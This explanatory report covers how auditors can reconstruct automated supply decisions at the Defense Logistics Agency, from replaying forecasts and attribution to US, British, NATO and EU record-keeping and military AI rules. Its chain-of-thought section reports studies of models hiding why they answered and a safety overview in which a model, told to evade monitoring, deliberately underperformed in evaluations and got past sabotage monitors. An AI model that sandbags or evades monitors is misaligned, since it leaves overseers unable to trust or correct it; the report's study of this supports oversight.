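A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. If an agent placed 10,000 orders a day, a choice with a 1% probability would occur about 100 times a day, so an auditor who selects orders that look odd should expect to find some of these. If none of the 100 replay runs matches the record, the auditor has more reason for concern, but should check whether the model or the data has changed before suspecting a forgery. The interval covers only chance variation between runs. If the vendor has updated the model since the purchase, the auditor has tested the new version, not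 the one that placed the order.

Repeated runs are more useful when the auditor changes one input and compares the results. In an earlier example, a supplier's data sheet contained the sentence "Split large orders to avoid delays". If the agent split the order in 90 of 100 runs with that sentence and in 5 of 100 without it, the sentence almost certainly influenced the agent. The auditor still could not be certain that the sentence caused the original split, because the agent sometimes splits orders without it.

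### Dividing one forecast among its inputs

Changing inputs one at a time is also the basis of feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of a prediction. Suppose a model forecasts demand of 5 seals a day from planned flying hours and recent orders, both of which are unusually high. The forecast would be 3 if both were typical, so the method divides the difference of 2 between them. High flying hours alone would raise the forecast to 4, and high recent orders alone to 3.5.

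The shares depend on which input changes first. A common method, the Shapley value, takes the average over every possible order.

| Order of changes | Share for flying hours | Share for recent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours first | 3 to 4: 1.0 | 4 to 5: 1.0 |
| Recent orders first | 3.5 to 5: 1.5 | 3 to 3.5: 0.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two averages add up to 2, as they should. An auditor could conclude that flying hours contributed more to this forecast and start by checking whether the flying plan was accurate.

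The result can mislead if the inputs are correlated. Units that fly more usually order more parts, so a model that relied entirely on flying hours could forecast almost as well as one that relied entirely on recent orders. Feature attribution would assign the whole difference of 2 to flying hours in the first model and to recent orders in the second. If the agency retrained its model every month, the explanation could switch from one input to the other while the forecast stayed at 5.

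The calculation also requires the model to forecast demand for unusual combinations of inputs, such as high flying hours with ordinary orders. If such a month never occurred in the training data, the forecast of 4 is a guess, and so are the shares based on it. The auditor can reduce this problem by changing both inputs together and giving them a joint share of 2, but this will not show which one was wrong.

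Even when the inputs are uncorrelated, a large share for flying hours means that the model relied heavily on flying hours. It does not prove that flying wears out seals. An auditor who suspects that a clerk entered some orders twice can learn more by removing the duplicates and running the forecast again. If the forecast falls from 5 to 4, the duplicate entries explain the purchase.

### Does written reasoning show what determined the answer?

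A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The stated reasons may not be what determined the answer, even if they read like an explanation. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, its influence was acknowledged in the reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A similar omission could mislead an auditor if an agent favoured a supplier because of a boast in the supplier's brochure but wrote that it had compared prices.

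Many models produce a long private chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases from Young's experiment in which the model had followed the hint. The chain of thought and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints most often in Young's experiment, but its rate of divergence here was 92.5%, so its private reasoning seems to have mentioned hints that its answers left out. An agency that stores only the visible answer would lose this evidence.

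The last steps of a model's reasoning may contribute least to its answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimated how much each step affected the final answer. Beyond a certain point, usually 70% or more of the way through, steps had almost no effect or made the correct answer less likely. An agent's concluding sentence about why it chose a supplier could therefore be poor evidence of the actual cause.

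*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests are too harsh because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. The paper's tests used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The objection is reasonable, since any short explanation leaves something out, but an auditor may need the missing information, especially if it was an instruction from a supplier.

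Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

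OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary text, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. A supply agency that upgraded its model could get an agent that behaves better but leaves weaker evidence of why it acted. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

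Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same parts of the model several times, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

An auditor can still use an agent's written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the agent wrote that Supplier A was cheapest, the auditor can compare the stored quotations. Even if price did not determine the choice, this tests whether the choice was defensible, which is often what the auditor needs to know.

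### How far DLA's preference for deterministic models reaches

DLA responds to these problems by avoiding language models for its main work. It focuses instead on deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Nextgov quotes Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, as saying that DLA justified its investment in AI by "focusing on deterministic models, which lead to a high degree of confidence". GovCIO Media's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that the agency considered tools such as ChatGPT but decided that logistics needed something more accurate and deterministic.

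If the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) keeps each version of a forecasting model and its inputs, an auditor can reproduce a forecast exactly in one run, with no need for a confidence interval. There seems little reason to give up exact replay for decisions that simple rules or forecasts can handle.

A decision that can be replayed can still be wrong. PACE applied its price limit consistently, but the limit was too loose. According to Bella, DLA's planning relies on five statistical methods that each use a single variable, such as past demand. These methods should be easy to replay, but they leave about 20% of items with too much stock and another 20% with too little. A forecast that just repeated past demand would be 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the one DLA publishes.

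A deterministic model can still be hard to explain. The random forest that changed 165,000 lead times can be deterministic once trained, but Bella writes that the team struggled to win support because such models "are not easily reverse engineered". DLA wants to move its planning from single-variable methods to machine learning because it expects better forecasts. An auditor could still replay those forecasts but would have more trouble finding out why they were wrong.

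The preference also does not cover everything DLA does. Roberts said that the agency already had AI agents in customer service and IT. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he described a virtual assistant that works with a portal where customers can check and cancel orders, and said he expected "digital employees" to follow. A customer service agent can affect purchasing. If it wrongly tells a unit that its seals are not coming, the unit may order them again, and the deterministic inventory program will count the second order as real demand.

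A rule requiring purchasing software to be deterministic might not exclude language models. With methods like CoRun, a language model can give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but changing one word in the prompt could still change which supplier it chooses. Roberts seems to want software whose behaviour people can predict, which is stricter than requiring repeatability.

Some tasks, such as reading a supplier's letter about a delay, need a language model or a person. DLA could have a model extract the new delivery date from the letter and a fixed program decide what to order. If the agency kept the letter and the extracted date, an auditor could replay the program exactly and check the date against the letter.

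## Which logistics, records and security rules already bind an automated system?

Whether an agency keeps the supplier's letter and the extracted date depends mostly on rules written without AI in mind. The United States already regulates how its forces record stock and account for equipment, what their computers log, and when officials may destroy a record. These rules bind the organisation that holds the goods or runs the system, so they usually apply whether a clerk or a program posted a transaction. They preserve evidence of what happened to the goods fairly well, but let the agency decide whether to keep much of the evidence about why software moved them.

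### Which rules cover a helicopter seal

The Department of Defense sets its main supply rules in DoDM 4140.01, a twelve-volume manual. *DoD Manual 4140.01, Volume 1* (2018) covers operational requirements, and Volume 11 covers inventory accountability. *DoDM 4140.01-V2* (2018) gives procedures for demand and supply planning, so it is the volume closest to a forecasting model's work.

The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists July 2025 changes to the volumes on sourcing, maintenance and delivery. It lists no change to the planning volume since November 2018, more than six years before DLA used a random forest to revise its lead times.

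The Defense Logistics Management Standards (DLM 4000.25) set out the messages and daily procedures for carrying out the manual's policy. A seal in a DLA depot falls under these stock rules. A $12,000 test stand that a maintenance unit uses to check seals would fall under a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.64, *Accountability and Management of DoD Equipment and Other Accountable Property* (2017). That instruction excludes operating supplies, software and any stock that Volume 11 covers. An agency that lets one program transfer both seals and test stands therefore has to follow two sets of record-keeping rules.

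The program is itself government property. Under DoDI 5000.76, the Department of Defense stays accountable for all its internal-use software until it formally removes the software from use. A program's property record can help an auditor establish that the program existed and whether the department has retired it, but it doesn't show what the program decided.

### The daily check between a depot and the stock's owner

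The depot that stores an item and the office that owns or manages it each have a computer system, and the two must show the same stock. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Physical Inventory Control* (2024), a chapter of DLM 4000.25, inventory systems are supposed to post every event that changes a balance as it happens. At the end of each day, the depot sends the owner its closing balance and the number of such transactions it has sent.

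Suppose Depot 7 starts the day with 298 seals and ships 80. It reports 41 transactions and a closing balance of 218, but the owner's system has received only 40 transactions and still shows 298. The missing message and the difference of 80 seals point to the same error, which staff can look for the next morning. The owner can also request an item's transaction history, and the standard includes a specific reply for when the depot has no history for that item.

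This check is useful for automated transfers because it exposes lost messages even when no one suspects a problem. But if a program at the depot releases seals without posting the transaction, both the count and the closing balance will omit it, and the two systems will show the same wrong figure until someone counts the seals on the shelf.

An auditor also has to know which balance a program used. The depot keeps an available-for-issue balance, which subtracts stock already allocated to pending orders. When software allocates the 80 seals, the available balance falls to 218, while 298 seals remain on the shelf. A program that used the wrong figure could order too many seals or allocate the same ones twice.

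The rules on physical counts assume that people do the counting. Counters must not know the recorded quantity, because a person who expects 298 items may be inclined to find 298. An agency that uses cameras or a scanning robot should likewise withhold the recorded figure from the software until the count is complete. If a depot counts only a sample and the result falls outside the permitted tolerance, it must discard the result and schedule another count. The new count may use another sample, but not the same one or part of it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 4140.73* separately requires a record of current inventory results that auditors can validate.

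The inventory chapter also divides receiving, posting and issuing among the workforce so that "no single individual" can damage the accuracy of the records. Having one program do all three jobs would defeat the purpose of segregating duties, although a literal reading of the rule might permit it because a program is not an individual. The chapter's suggested alternatives, closer supervision and two-person counting teams, don't help much when one program posts thousands of entries overnight. By contrast, the Defense Logistics Agency wrote its control programme for automated purchasing with software in mind.

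### What a property record must contain

For equipment such as the test stand, DoDI 5000.64 requires a transaction log suitable for audit. The property record must identify the item and give its quantity, condition, location and status. It must also name the accountable organisation and the one with custody, give the type and date of the transaction, and refer to a supporting document such as a contract or receiving report. The requirement covers property that cost at least $5,000. It also covers controlled or sensitive items and property given to contractors, regardless of cost.

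Staff must post a completed transaction within seven working days, and each armed service or agency defines when a transaction is complete. That delay matters more when software acts on the record every night. A unit that completes the transfer of a test stand on Monday, 1 June 2026 and posts it on Wednesday, 10 June has met the deadline, but a nightly program could have run nine times with the wrong location by then. An agency that automates decisions about equipment may need a much shorter deadline than the instruction sets.

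The instruction separates transfers of custody from transfers of accountability. During shipment, the sender remains accountable until the receiver formally acknowledges receipt. Sender and receiver should agree in writing how they will establish receipt, and that agreement is the obvious place to set conditions for relying on a sensor at the gate.

Staff must count equipment at least every three years, and classified or sensitive property every year. The required accuracy is 98%, or 100% for classified and sensitive items. Some organisations may count by exception, treating a documented maintenance job or move as proof that an item exists. The evidence must come from people who handled the item but were not responsible for looking after it. A transfer that software made only in the ledger shouldn't qualify, because nobody handled the item.

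The property system must be evaluated at least once a year against a recognised standard for auditing computer or service-provider controls. A contractor's system may not replace the government's own record, although one did for the F-35 parts pool. The Air Force has a stricter arrangement for some contractor-managed stock. The contractor's system sends transactions to the Air Force's property system through the department's routing hub, and the two systems compare warehouse and in-transit balances daily. The in-transit balance includes every shipment without a matching receipt, however old, so a lost shipment stays visible.

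### What the security log must show

The stock and property records describe the goods. An auditor usually turns to the security log for evidence of which account posted a transfer and from where.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US law makes mandatory for most federal computer systems. National security systems use the same catalogue under separate rules. The catalogue's audit controls require each log entry to show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of any person or program involved. The entry for a transfer might show that the account "inventory-04" posted it successfully at 02:14.

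The agency chooses which events to log, so it could record every login but no stock transfers. It must explain why its choice is adequate for investigating incidents. An auditor can ask for that explanation to see whether anyone considered automated decisions. The agency also decides how long to keep the log and how often staff review it.

Another choice is whether the system should shut down, overwrite its oldest entries or carry on without recording anything if logging fails. Shutting down is probably right for a program that buys seals. For one that sends blood to a field hospital, a gap in the log may do less harm than a shutdown, though staff would then need another way to record the deliveries.

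At the highest security level, SP 800-53 requires strong evidence that a person, or "a process acting on behalf of" a person, performed certain actions. It is one of the few general rules that clearly cover software acting for someone. The agency decides which actions the requirement covers. NIST revised SP 800-53 in August 2025 and added a control on log format, which may make entries from different systems easier to compare.

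Memorandum M-21-31, which the White House budget office issued in August 2021, set more specific logging duties for federal agencies. It did not cover national security systems, which have separate rules. The memorandum listed fields to log, such as an accurate time, a user identity, a transaction identifier and the command executed. Agencies had to keep most of these logs for 12 months where staff could search them quickly, then for another 18 months in cheaper storage. They also had to give the logs to the national cybersecurity agency and the FBI on request.

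The memorandum followed a major breach of government networks and was meant to help investigators trace intruders. A command from an authorised account to order 5,000 seals would look normal in such a log. The log could prove that the inventory program sent the command, but it would not need to contain the forecast behind the order.

### How long the records last

US federal records law requires each agency to document its decisions and essential transactions adequately, whatever form the information takes. Its regulations require records that let Congress and other authorised bodies scrutinise the agency, and they cover substantive decisions reached electronically. This comes close to a legal duty to keep decisions auditable. But the law does not specify which fields a decision record must contain, so an agency could argue that the transfer order alone documents a transfer adequately.

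An agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The general schedule lets agencies destroy most purchasing and payment records six years after final payment, many routine supply records after three years, and most cybersecurity logs after 30 months. Agencies with a business need may keep these records longer. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2024) adds guidelines on the minimum time to keep records that support the audit of the department's accounts.

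The Defense Logistics Agency's *Update to Document Retention Periods in DLM 4000.25 Series of Manuals* (2017) removed most of the fixed retention periods for military supply messages because they could conflict with the approved schedules of individual services and agencies. It required each service and agency to follow its own schedule instead.

The review behind this change showed that the old retention periods were uncertain. The routing hub kept purchase orders for at least seven years because they counted as legal documents, but DLA's records manager could not find the source of that requirement. The hub also archived all its outgoing transactions permanently. The reviewers asked it to check that this did not violate the schedule, so keeping everything forever is not necessarily lawful.

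The Defense Logistics Agency kept one fixed retention period, a rule that depots must hold proof of shipment for two years, after an objection from the officials responsible for arms transfers to other countries. They pointed out that a foreign customer might report missing goods up to 15 months after the bill and then contest the answer. If the depot had already destroyed its proof, the US government might have to refund the customer.

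The drafters acknowledged that the change had a drawback. Each organisation may now keep the same kind of record for a different length of time, and outsiders may not be able to tell. The U.S. Air Force version of the property instruction, for example, refers staff to the Air Force's own schedule. Suppose DLA keeps a dispatch record for six years and an Army unit keeps the receipt for three. An auditor investigating in the fifth year will be able to confirm that the seals left the depot but not whether they arrived.

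The hub's archive may help in such cases. In 2017 it linked each message the hub received to the different version the hub passed on. An auditor can use these links to check whether a quantity changed in translation between two systems. Investigators in 2017 also regularly asked DLA for copies of a particular vendor's transactions.

### The duties side by side

"Component" in this table means an armed service, defence agency or other part of the Department of Defense.

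| Rule | Whom it binds | Which record it demands | How long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoDM 4140.01 | Components that manage supply stock | Supply and inventory records, with details in DLM 4000.25 | Component's approved schedule | Component managers, through internal-control reviews |
| DLM 4000.25 | Depots and stock owners | Every change in balance, a daily transaction count and a closing balance | Component's approved schedule | The owner daily, and counting teams |
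| DoDI 5000.64 | Components that hold equipment and similar property | A full transaction log for each accountable item | Component's approved schedule | Property officers, with counts at least every three years and yearly system evaluations |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Operators of federal computer systems | Type, time, place, source, outcome and identity for each logged event | The agency decides | Security staff and assessors |
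| M-21-31 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Security events, including the user and command where relevant | 12 months, then 18 in cheaper storage | Agency security staff; federal investigators on request |
| Federal records law | Every federal agency | Adequate documentation of decisions and essential transactions | Schedule approved by the National Archives | Agency records officers and the National Archives |

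A transfer that made no sense could satisfy everyone in the last column, because none of them has the job of judging whether a program's decision was good. The stock owner checks that two balances agree, the security assessor checks that the system writes a log, and the records officer checks that staff keep the log long enough.

### One automated transfer put through the rules

At 02:14 on 9 June 2026, an inventory program moves 80 seals from Depot 7 to Depot 9 because forecast demand at Depot 9 has risen from 4 a day to 5. The program rules out buying new seals as too slow, and nobody reviews the transfer.

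| What an auditor wants to know | Do the stock, security and records rules preserve it? |
|---|---|
| What moved, how many and where? | Yes, with entries at both ends |
| Did the depot's and owner's records agree? | Yes, through the daily comparison |
| Which account acted, and when? | Yes, if the agency chose to log such events |
| Which version of the program ran? | Indirectly, through records of changes to the system |
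| Which version of the forecasting model ran? | Only if the agency controls the model in the same way as other software |
| What stock figures did the program read? | Partly, because the transaction history gives the posted balance |
| What data produced the forecast of 5? | Neither the stock messages nor the security log needs to include it |
| Which options did the program reject? | No specific requirement |
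| Did a person review the transfer? | The log identifies the account, but not whether anyone looked |

Change records can show which version of the program made a transfer. SP 800-53 requires agencies to record controlled changes to systems of moderate or high importance. If those records show that version 4.2 went into service on 1 May and version 4.3 on 20 June, version 4.2 must have made any transfer between those dates. This works less well for a model that staff retrain every month and load as a data file, because they may not treat each new file as a change to the system. It fails for a hosted model that the vendor updates without notice.

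The stock figures are also only partly recoverable. The auditor can work backwards from the transaction history to the balance at 02:14. But if the program read a copy of the stock table from the previous evening, it acted on a different figure that the history won't show. Under DoDI 5000.64, staff are to note in a property record when historical information is unavailable. Doing the same for stock decisions would at least stop an auditor from mistaking a reconstructed balance for the one the program used.

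Any specific duty covering the forecast data would most likely be in the planning volume of DoDM 4140.01 or the agency's own records schedule. If neither contains one, the auditor has to rely on the general duty to document decisions. That duty can reasonably be read to cover the forecast, because nobody can understand why the seals moved without it. The argument is weaker for rejected options, because agencies have never expected a clerk to write down every depot considered and rejected. Software can list them with little effort, so an agency has less excuse for leaving them out, but the general rules were not written with that ability in mind.

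Even the records that the rules require may not last long enough for a later investigation. If the agency keeps each one only for the general retention period, it could destroy the security log in December 2028 and routine supply records from June 2029. If a seal that left Depot 9 in 2027 failed in a helicopter in 2035, an investigator might have the seal and its stock number but no record of why the seal was at that depot.

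An agency can close most of these gaps without new legislation. It could define the decision record as a type of federal record, list its fields, and ask the National Archives to approve a retention period that starts when the item leaves service. DoDM 8180.01, a 2023 manual, already covers planning information technology for electronic records. The best time to do this is before the agency buys the software, because having a vendor add a field during development costs far less than having staff recover data the software never saved.

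### Logistics assurance in Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain and Australia also rely largely on general duties to keep accounts and records. In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the Ministry of Defence's accounts every year. In the early 2010s the office qualified the accounts, meaning it did not fully endorse them, partly because the ministry lacked adequate evidence for its inventory and spare parts. However, the audit tests large totals and would cover a transfer of 80 seals only if the transfer fell within a sample.

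The ministry's logistics rules are in the Defence Logistics Framework, which replaced an older manual, JSP 886. The Public Records Act 1958 ranks above these rules and defines records to include information conveyed by any means, so an automated stock decision can be a public record. But the act mainly covers choosing records for permanent preservation and keeping them safe. It does not set how long to keep the record of an ordinary stock transfer or list what the entry must contain.

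Australian law comes closer to what an auditor needs. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires the head of each government body, including the Department of Defence, to keep records that "properly record and explain" its transactions and financial position. On a plain reading, a purchase would be hard to explain without the forecast that triggered it, whether a person or a program placed the order. Because the act is about financial accountability, it offers less help with a transfer between depots that changes neither spending nor the total value of the stock. The Auditor-General audits the department's financial statements each year and can also examine particular activities, such as stock management. The Archives Act 1983 generally prohibits officials from destroying government records without permission from the National Archives of Australia or another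 legal basis.

NATO's main quality standards apply to suppliers, not to a military's own stock decisions. AQAP-2110 adds military requirements to ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and suppliers must follow it when their contract requires it. A government quality representative can inspect the supplier's work and records. If the supplier is in another member country, the buyer can ask that country's authorities to inspect instead. They decide how much to inspect based on risk, so no single inspection interval applies to every factory.

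A companion standard, AQAP-2210, covers the quality of software that suppliers develop. It can give a buyer evidence of how a contractor planned, tested and controlled an inventory program before delivery. Once a depot runs the program, national rules govern each transfer.

NATO's codification system produces the stock numbers its members share. A national codification bureau assigns each item's number and describes and classifies the item under common rules. The bureau is usually in the country that designed or makes the item. If it describes a seal wrongly, programs in several countries may treat that seal as a substitute for one it can't replace. The codification records can help an auditor find the error, but each country would have to search its own systems for the orders that resulted.

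## What do military AI rules add?

The general rules on stock and records usually preserve the fact that software moved 80 seals, but may not preserve the forecast behind the move. Several governments have adopted rules for military AI, and under most of them, people are supposed to be able to trace or understand what the software does. The evidence they call for is mainly about how developers built and tested a system, and very little of it is about what the system decided on a particular night.

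### From "traceable" to "AI-first" in the United States

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its AI systems are supposed to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the traceable principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

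In this principle, "auditable" describes the design. An inspector could cite the principle to ask which order history developers used to train the model that forecast demand of 5 seals a day, and how they tested it. The principle doesn't mention individual forecasts or the purchases they trigger. The department also promises understanding only to its own staff.

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes replacing or adapting most of the US Defense Department's AI vocabulary to match NIST's. The exceptions are "responsible" and "traceable", which CSET considers unique to the department's mission. A supplier whose product meets a civilian standard for explainable AI therefore can't assume it is traceable in the military sense.

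In a May 2021 memorandum, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, turned the principles into six "tenets". They cover governance, users' trust in AI, the life cycle of AI products, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. *DoD Policy Calls for “Responsible AI” in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, says that Hicks wanted these ideas built into the department's requirements and purchasing processes. This is probably the most useful part of the memorandum for an auditor. If the requirements for an AI purchasing agent include recording each decision, the contractor has to build that feature and testers can check it.

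A 2022 implementation plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort. A new strategy in January 2026 shifted the emphasis to speed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on October 14, 2026, the strategy called for an "AI first" force, set new timelines for AI development and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. The strategy also stated that responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". These constraints are typically part of a vendor's terms of use, so removing them need not affect logging.

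The strategy did not repeal the earlier principles, but it created a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute, including those principles.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda. Another, which has "Enhance Auditability" in its title, reorganises Advana, the department's main data platform, and gives it a dedicated financial management capability, according to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026). "Auditability" there seems to refer mostly to the department's accounts. Better financial data would help an auditor find the payment for a seal, but not necessarily the forecast that led someone to buy it.

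### Which texts bind a supply agency

The Department of Defense (2021) addressed Hicks's memorandum to the directors of its agencies, among others, and the Department of War (2026) did the same with the January strategy, so both apply to DLA. They are instructions to subordinates within the department, but a supplier or a member of the public could not easily enforce them.

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the 2021 text was a memo and "not a department instruction", a more formal type of rule, though the department had signalled that staff should implement it (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The 2026 strategy is also a memorandum, but it is newer, comes from the secretary himself and has deadlines. An official who must choose between meeting a deadline and following a tenet would probably expect a superior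 to ask about the deadline.

Congress can impose firmer duties through the annual defence authorisation act. *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from INSS at the National Defense University, notes that both armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 act called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to assess and oversee models. The final act requires such a team and gives the department until June 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing its models. The framework is mandatory, but the department will write most of its content. The framework could require every purchasing model to save its inputs, or concentrate on accuracy and security and leave logging to each agency.

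The department's best-known AI rule, DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, does not apply to supply software. Its 2023 version calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it expressly excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a program that orders seals or an unarmed drone that delivers them.

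The directive would not cover software that allocates ammunition either, because the directive is about selecting and engaging targets, and this software chooses who receives the ammunition. The software's decision could still matter more than any single shot, for example if two units are short of missiles and it sends the last ten to one of them.

### What GAO learned from ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each between June 12 and August 14, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's report, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. DLA was not among them. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

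| What GAO asked about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did its requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs once it is in use? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |
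| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

These figures come from Bot Mutiny and from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers about requirements are the most worrying for an auditor, because a feature missing from the requirements is likely to be missing from the product. The answers about monitoring are harder to interpret, because "don't know" may mean that nobody has planned any monitoring, or only that the respondent was not the person planning it. Czyz also told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Finding risks is not a failing. The four offices that found none may have had safe projects, or they may not have checked thoroughly.

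The department had reported 378 AI projects as of February 2026, and officials thought the number was probably higher. GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot show how common these problems are across the department, so the survey does not establish that 30% of military AI systems lack a monitoring plan. The survey also ended months before the January 2026 strategy, so its answers don't reflect the strategy's effects.

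Some respondents described obstacles. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Both problems could easily arise in logistics, where shipping plans may be classified and an agency may rent its model from a vendor.

The department's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help, was short of staff. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported projects. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the division's parent office, the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan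 were still incomplete.

A working council that brings the armed services and agencies together on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

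GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. The department did not respond to NPR's question about when it planned to act.

There is some reason to doubt that the department will act quickly. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out two older recommendations, one on who is responsible for what in AI work and the other on identifying its AI workforce. The department had partly agreed with the workforce recommendation and promised in August 2024 to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. But it said it needed more money, and it had provided no further information by September 2025.

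### What Britain and NATO ask for

Britain's main military AI rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal policy manual. The first part of JSP 936 is a "directive" that staff must follow, so it is closer to a binding instruction than Hicks's memorandum was. JSP 936 covers AI throughout the ministry, including AI in stock-management software.

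JSP 936 builds on five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". To support this, the manual requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams to assess the ethical risks and document how they developed and tested the system. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

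Suppose a British depot used a learned model to move 80 seals. An inspector could ask for the name of the senior officer, the risk assessment, the approval and the test records, and tell fairly quickly if any were missing. The inspector could also ask whether the depot's staff understood the transfer, since the principle extends to outputs. But JSP 936 does not prescribe a common set of fields for each decision, so the depot might answer with a general description of the model.

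NATO members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The text refers to review methods and to checks at the NATO or national level, but leaves each member to decide what those checks involve and what documents they produce. The principles are political commitments, so no NATO inspector can fail a national depot for breaching them. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard meant to turn the principles into practical checks.

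These differences would matter in a shared stock of parts like the F-35 pool. Suppose software sent a scarce engine part to one country ahead of another. A British auditor might expect a risk assessment approved by a named official, and an American one might ask for design documents. Both could receive what they asked for and still be unable to tell why that country came first. The partners would need to agree on a decision record in the pool's contract, because none of their AI policies supplies one.

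### The EU's logging rule as a yardstick

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells the same forecasting product to an army and a hospital may have duties under the act for the hospital's version. But the strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, and ordinary inventory software would probably not count as high-risk.

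Article 12 of the act is still a useful comparison because it covers logs directly. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale and check how it operates. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

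If a military agency voluntarily applied this rule to its decision on 3 March 2026 to buy 300 seals, the inventory program would have to log events. But the rule's wording is too general to guarantee that the log would include the forecast of 5 a day. The agency could delete the log in early September, three months after the seals arrived and probably long before any wore out.

Article 12 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. With few changes, a supply agency could use this list to record when the program ran, which stock table it read, which forecast led to the order and who, if anyone, checked the order. This record would leave out the software version and the rejected options,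 but it would preserve more of the decision than any of the military principles explicitly requires.

### International standards on AI management and logging

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have one standard for managing AI and another for logging what it does. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, including who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it corrects problems. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets this standard. In 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for these bodies.

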